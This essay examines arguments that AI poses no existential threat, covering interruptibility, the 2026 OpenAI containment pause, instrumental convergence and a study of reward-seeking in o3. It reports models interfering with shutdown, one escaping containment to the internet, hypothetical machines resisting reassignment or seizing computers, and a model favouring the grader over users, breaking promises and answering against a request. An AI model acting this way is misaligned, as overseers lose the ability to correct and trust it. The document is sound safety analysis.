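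Orseau and Armstrong's solution treats an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's choice of actions. Whether the override distorts what the robot learns depends on the learning method. A method called Sarsa estimates a situation's value from the action that actually follows, so the estimate for going out falls to 0.5 when people keep forcing the robot back inside. Q-learning, another standard method, uses the best action available in the situation. The best action outside is still to carry a box, so the estimate stays at 1 and the robot doesn't learn to avoid interruption. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is "safely interruptible" in this sense and that Sarsa can be made so with a small change. They extended the result to an idealized learner too powerful for any real computer to run.

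The proof covers only what a machine learns in the long run, after trying every action in every situation again and again, so people must sometimes let the machine continue when they would rather step in. It also assumes the override works whenever someone uses it. The method removes one motive for disabling the button but not all of them, and it doesn't determine when people should press the button. The proof also doesn't automatically apply to today's language models, which developers often train with methods that, like Sarsa, learn from the actions actually taken.

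Defant thinks the problem would hardly arise. He quotes the AI engineer Emmanuel Maggiori, who asks why anyone would include "disable the off-switch" among the actions that a coffee-delivery robot can try. That is a fair point about a robot with a short, fixed list of actions, but it is much weaker for current AI agents that write and run their own programs, because nobody lists in advance everything a program might do. Researchers have since found that, in tests, some language models interfere with attempts to shut them down.

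### OpenAI's pause in 2026

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its research models had gained limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September 2026 and resumed on 1 October. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

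Shermer could fairly cite this as support. People noticed a problem, stopped expensive work for eleven days and resumed it with stricter controls, much as Schmidt had predicted. The episode also counts against the idea that commercial pressure will always prevent a company from stopping.

But the containment had already failed when OpenAI acted, and the company had a chance to correct it because the access was limited. OpenAI also stopped work inside its own laboratory. A service that hospitals or banks relied on would be harder to switch off, and halting OpenAI's computers would not stop a copy running elsewhere. One company's pause also does not oblige its competitors to stop.

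The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem and agree that it is serious. Whether 35 seconds is quick enough depends on the machine. "Apocalypse AI" quotes Yudkowsky's calculation that a mind running a million times as fast as a human brain would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Such a mind would have more than a year to think before the halt took effect. A model that writes a hundred words a second would produce 3,500 words in that time, which is enough to issue many commands but allows much less planning.

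## Would a machine want to take over? Motives, emotions and Stuart Russell's reply

Shermer's remaining two arguments in "Apocalypse AI" are about motive. If a machine doesn't want to harm people, it may not matter how fast it improves or whether its off switch works.

In his Scientific American column, Shermer says that doomsday stories often rest on a false analogy between natural and artificial intelligence. He takes this from *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015), where Pinker wrote that such stories project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Natural selection produced despots and serial killers in one species of primate, and Pinker sees no reason for an engineered system to share their motives. He finds it telling that few prophets of doom consider that AI might "naturally develop along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate.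 Shermer calls this outcome "equally possible", a claim Pinker did not make.

The other argument comes from the science writer Michael Chorost. Shermer writes that a computer that "wants" to turn the world into paperclips must have emotions. Chorost adds that a machine with wants would face rewards and punishments, "including punishments from us for behaving badly".

In his 2017 *Skeptic* essay, *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat*, Shermer applies both arguments to "evil" machines. In a passage that Torres quotes, he says that an evil superintelligence would need traits such as acquisitiveness, vengeance and bellicosity. He thinks that writers, most of them male, have projected these traits onto machines, and that no programmer would bother to include them. Yet early in the essay he describes two kinds of dystopia, one in which malevolent machines enslave or exterminate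 people, and another in which an "amoral" machine destroys them inadvertently because it doesn't care about them. His remarks about vengeance and male psychology address only the first kind, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky are worried about the second.

A machine without human psychology would also lack the parts of it that protect us. Skeptic's *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence*, an essay from the same 2017 issue, agrees that AI systems will probably lack aggression, but expects them to lack empathy, fairness and respect too. A machine that developed "along female lines" would have a nicer psychology, but still a human one.

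### Does wanting require feeling?

Chorost made his case at more length in *Slate* in 2016, and SelfAwarePatterns' *Let artificial intelligence evolve?* (2016) reproduces passages from it. In them, he says a dangerous AI would have to want something, such as to cover the Earth in solar panels. When people resisted, it would have to imagine countermeasures and want to carry them out. He argues that wanting requires feeling, and that computer scientists had no idea how to make software feel.

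Torres calls Shermer's use of this argument perhaps the most egregious error in the *Skeptic* essay. A bulldozer with a shoe wedged against its throttle can wreck a city without feeling anything. Torres also borrows Häggström's question of whether a heat-seeking missile needs emotions to strike its target. The missile is the better example because it changes course when the target does. It still can't devise a new plan when the old one fails, which is the ability Chorost had in mind. A chess program does this when it anticipates an opponent's resistance and finds a way around it, yet hardly anyone supposes that it feels a desire to win.

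Pinker's account of motivation also conflicts with that of Chorost, Shermer's other authority, who denies that a system can have purposes without feelings. In the essay that Shermer quotes, Pinker describes motivation as "a kind of feedback and control". He expands on this in a 2019 book chapter, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, where he defines purpose as the control of operations to change the world, guided by the gap between its current state and a goal state. A thermostat meets that description, so on Pinker's account a system can have purposes without any feelings.

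Even if a thermostat doesn't really "want" a warm room, as Chorost could reply, a machine could still carry out a plan that kills people without wanting to in his sense, and that would be no less dangerous.

Chorost also proposed a way to give machines feelings, which Shermer does not mention in the column. Robots would evolve in a lethally complex environment until they had sensations, and moral intuitions would follow. SelfAwarePatterns accepts Chorost's point about wanting but rejects this proposal as dangerous. Evolution also produced sharks that eat their siblings in the womb, so the surviving robots might be intelligent without being moral.

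### Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine"

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, had answered the motive argument in the 2014 Edge discussion. He addressed the contributors as a group and named Brooks, on the question of timing, but not Shermer, so his reply was not a rebuttal of Shermer specifically.

Russell begins with the story of the physicist Leo Szilard. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, a leading authority on the atom, dismissed hopes of atomic power as "the merest moonshine". The next day, Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction while crossing a road near Russell Square in London. On 3 March 1939 he demonstrated that splitting uranium released neutrons, and went home thinking that "the world was headed for grief". Russell uses the story against Brooks's talk of centuries, to argue that a breakthrough may come only hours after an expert calls it impossible.

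That is a fair warning about expert denials, but only Szilard's idea came within hours of Rutherford's remark. The demonstration came five and a half years after the idea, and the bomb nearly twelve years after it. Pinker observes that experts have also announced advances that never came, such as nuclear-powered cars and underwater cities. Russell says the story doesn't prove AI will end the world. He thinks worry requires only a convincing argument that the possibility is more than infinitesimal.

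Russell concedes that many arguments for worry are bad, including blunt appeals to Moore's law and stories in which consciousness and evil intent spontaneously emerge. But he complains that many contributors seemed to be answering those and ignoring the more substantial arguments of Bostrom and of Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had written about the drives that advanced AI systems would share.

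In Russell's version the danger is a machine that makes very good decisions for the wrong objective. By a good decision he means one with a high expected score on the system's utility function, the quantity that its designers have told it to increase. He sees three difficulties:

- The utility function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down.
- Any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources, because both help with its assigned task.
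- If the objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables that the system can affect, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

For example, suppose a program divides 100 units of water among farms, factories and a river. Each use is worth the square root of the water it gets, so each extra unit adds less value than the one before. People care about all three uses, so the best division is 33⅓ units each, worth 17.3 in total. But the designers forgot to include the river in the program's objective, so *n* is 3 and *k* is 2. The program sends 50 units to the farms, 50 to the factories and none to the river. Compared with the equal division, its score rises from 11.5 to 14.1, while the value to people falls from 17.3 to 14.1.

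The program takes water from the river without any hostility, because water adds to the score on a farm but not in the river. If the designers notice the mistake and require at least 20 units for the river, the program will leave exactly 20.

Russell was right to say "often" rather than "always". The river dries up because the farms need its water, but the program would have no reason to repaint the boats, since paint uses no water. The damage also depends on how much the system controls, and Russell had in mind a system connected through the Internet to most of our infrastructure. He compares the result to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which people get exactly what they ask for.

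Russell wanted the field to change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence provably aligned with human values. Even fairly unintelligent machines would need this alignment if they worked around people. He wrote that researchers should treat alignment as part of AI, just as containment is part of nuclear fusion research. He considered regulation of basic research infeasible and misdirected.

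### Why different goals could lead to the same plans

In MIRI's reply to the Edge discussion, which appeared before Russell's, Muehlhauser begins his answer to Pinker by agreeing with his 2014 comment that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Muehlhauser recognized this as what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system at any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. The name comes from axes at right angles, where the position on one doesn't determine the position on the other. Pinker still accepted the claim when he debated Russell in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential* (2020), though he thought the term was a fancy name for David Hume's old distinction between reason and the passions.

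Both sides accept that intelligence doesn't lead to a desire for conquest, and by the same reasoning it doesn't lead to benevolence either. The column leaves out Pinker's sentence about goals being "extraneous" to intelligence, the part of his argument that his critics agree with.

The disagreement begins with instrumental convergence, the claim that capable systems with very different goals will have the same intermediate aims. Muehlhauser's example is a machine that calculates digits of pi. It has a reason to acquire all the computers it can, because more computers mean more digits, and a reason to stop people who might interfere. Torres compares us to ants on a building site, which construction workers kill without any hatred. The argument also weakens Shermer's point about acquisitiveness, since a programmer needn't include it if it follows from the goal, though the same argument doesn't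 apply to vengeance.

The same reasoning applies to Kelly's argument, in his comment on The Technium, that people would simply reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked. Kelly doubted that an AI would lock them out, because it was "unclear how an unalterable program is an advantage to an AI", and thought it might just as well decide to let anyone change it. Muehlhauser replies that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later. Suppose the pi machine expects to calculate a trillion more digits if people leave it alone, and none if they reassign it to forecasting the weather. If reassigned, it would lose all those digits without getting any closer to its present goal.

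Kelly partly gives this answer himself. He notes that people, apart from a few yogis, can't easily rewrite their own minds, and that evolution may have favoured this as a protection which AIs might need too. Muehlhauser concedes in a footnote that a machine would accept changes from someone it strongly trusted to make those changes better than it could, but he doesn't think a superhuman AI would see humans that way. Russell has since tried to build on something like this exception. In the 2020 debate he proposed machines designed to account for their uncertainty about what people want, which would change how they behave. He admits that these machines could fail too, for instance by altering people's preferences.

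Pinker calls the argument about self-preservation fallacious, noting that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet and that a honeybee dies when it stings. The phone shows that a complex device need not plan for its own survival, but the argument concerns systems that do make plans towards a goal. The bee fits the argument rather well, because instrumental convergence predicts self-preservation only where survival helps achieve the goal. The bee's sting protects the colony, so by Pinker's own account its death serves the goal that evolution gave it.

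Muehlhauser goes too far, however, when he says that taking over the world is a really good idea for almost any goal. Suppose the pi machine can calculate a trillion digits by cooperating with its owners or a thousand trillion by seizing the world's computers, but calculates none if the seizure fails. Seizure then has the better expected result whenever its chance of success exceeds one in a thousand. Now suppose the goal is to calculate one trillion digits and stop, and cooperation works 99.9% of the time. This limited goal removes nearly all of the reason for seizure, which is now better only if its chance of success exceeds 99.9%.

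Skeptic's companion essay warns that limited goals are hard to specify. A machine that only has to put one strawberry on a plate, but tries to make success as likely as possible, could use the world's computers to keep checking that the strawberry is there, for ever smaller gains in certainty. A machine that stops at "good enough" would not need to do this, though the essay answers that it might build a more ambitious helper to do the job. Nobody has shown that every useful system must behave like this.

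### Would anyone give a machine such a goal?

Pinker thinks the stories about wrong goals refute themselves. In the 2019 chapter, he says they require engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people meant. He argues that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "*is* intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to install, and that the same is true of the ability to work out what a speaker intends.

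This is hard to reconcile with what he grants about goals. If goals are extraneous to intelligence, then intelligence may help a system balance the goals it has, but it won't add one that the designers left out. The water program balances farms and factories perfectly. A smarter version would understand that people also want a river, but that knowledge wouldn't change what it did unless its objective gave weight to what people want.

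Pinker's argument about engineers is stronger. Nobody designs a car only to get from A to B as fast as possible; cars also have brakes and mufflers. Russell replied in the Future of Life Institute debate that any list of goals amounts to a single ranking of possible futures, so the question is whether the ranking leaves anything out. A list of a thousand goals might omit a million others. Nobody would think to include the colour of the sky, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. Russell also doubts that testing would catch every mistake, since Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed an arithmetic fault.

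Torres compares values to a telephone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't reach someone 90% similar to the right person. This makes the omissions sound fatal. Some may be, but the one in the water program was not, because a rule protecting 20 units of the river undid much of the damage. Russell accepts that adding to the list reduces the risk, though he considers the whole approach a broken way to design AI.

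He offered the fossil fuel industry as a case that has already happened, an idea he credits to the computer scientist Danny Hillis. Companies pursued profit without accounting for the climate, and they outmanoeuvred the people who objected. Pinker preferred a simpler explanation, that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. But damage that nobody has to pay for is what Russell means by a variable missing from the objective.

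Pinker and Russell agreed more on the forecast than on the argument. Pinker agreed that a powerful optimizer with a single goal would be dangerous, and conceded that he might have overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. Russell said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us, partly because there would probably be early warnings. But he insisted that engineers prevent failures by discussing them in advance. Pinker thought that talk of extinction drew clever people away from work on climate change and pandemics.

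### What training has taught models

All of this assumes that designers choose a machine's goal. Developers of current language models have less control than that. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often another program, scores a model's output, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. Training therefore already uses something like Chorost's rewards and punishments, whether or not models feel anything.

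Skeptic's companion essay warned in 2017 that such a system learns to collect rewards, which is not the same as wanting its trainer to be satisfied. The difference is hard to detect because a model that does whatever the grader rewards and one that does what its developers intended behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. The team, from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The "grader gap" is the rate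 at which the first copy writes comprehensions minus the rate at which the second does. If the rates were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 points. A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader's preference, and a negative gap means it tends to follow the leadership's.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. Later versions tended to side more with the grader, against both users and developers. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the gap stayed near zero, so the training had not simply made the model more responsive to authority in general.

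Honesty changed in a similar way. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it could not complete its task without that tool. Whether a late version kept the promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task, while an early version's behaviour depended on this much less. In another example, a user asked a late version for a random odd number, and a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

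Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for reward. One had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a model with a weaker tendency to cheat, as the team would expect if the gap measures what they think it does.

Chorost was right that rewards can shape a machine's behaviour, but in these results they also taught the model to attend to whoever was giving them. A model that keeps promises because it thinks a grader is checking may stop when it thinks nobody is. The odd-number case also counts against Pinker, because the model understood the request and disregarded it.

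None of this is close to a wish to dominate. The models chose a style of loop, broke a promise in a test or gave an even number. Højmark and colleagues did not report any model trying to seize control of its grader, and their measure can't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. They also studied versions without safety training, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the models people use. But no programmer wrote "please the grader" into o3, which undercuts Shermer's assumption that a machine would have only the motives someone chose to include.
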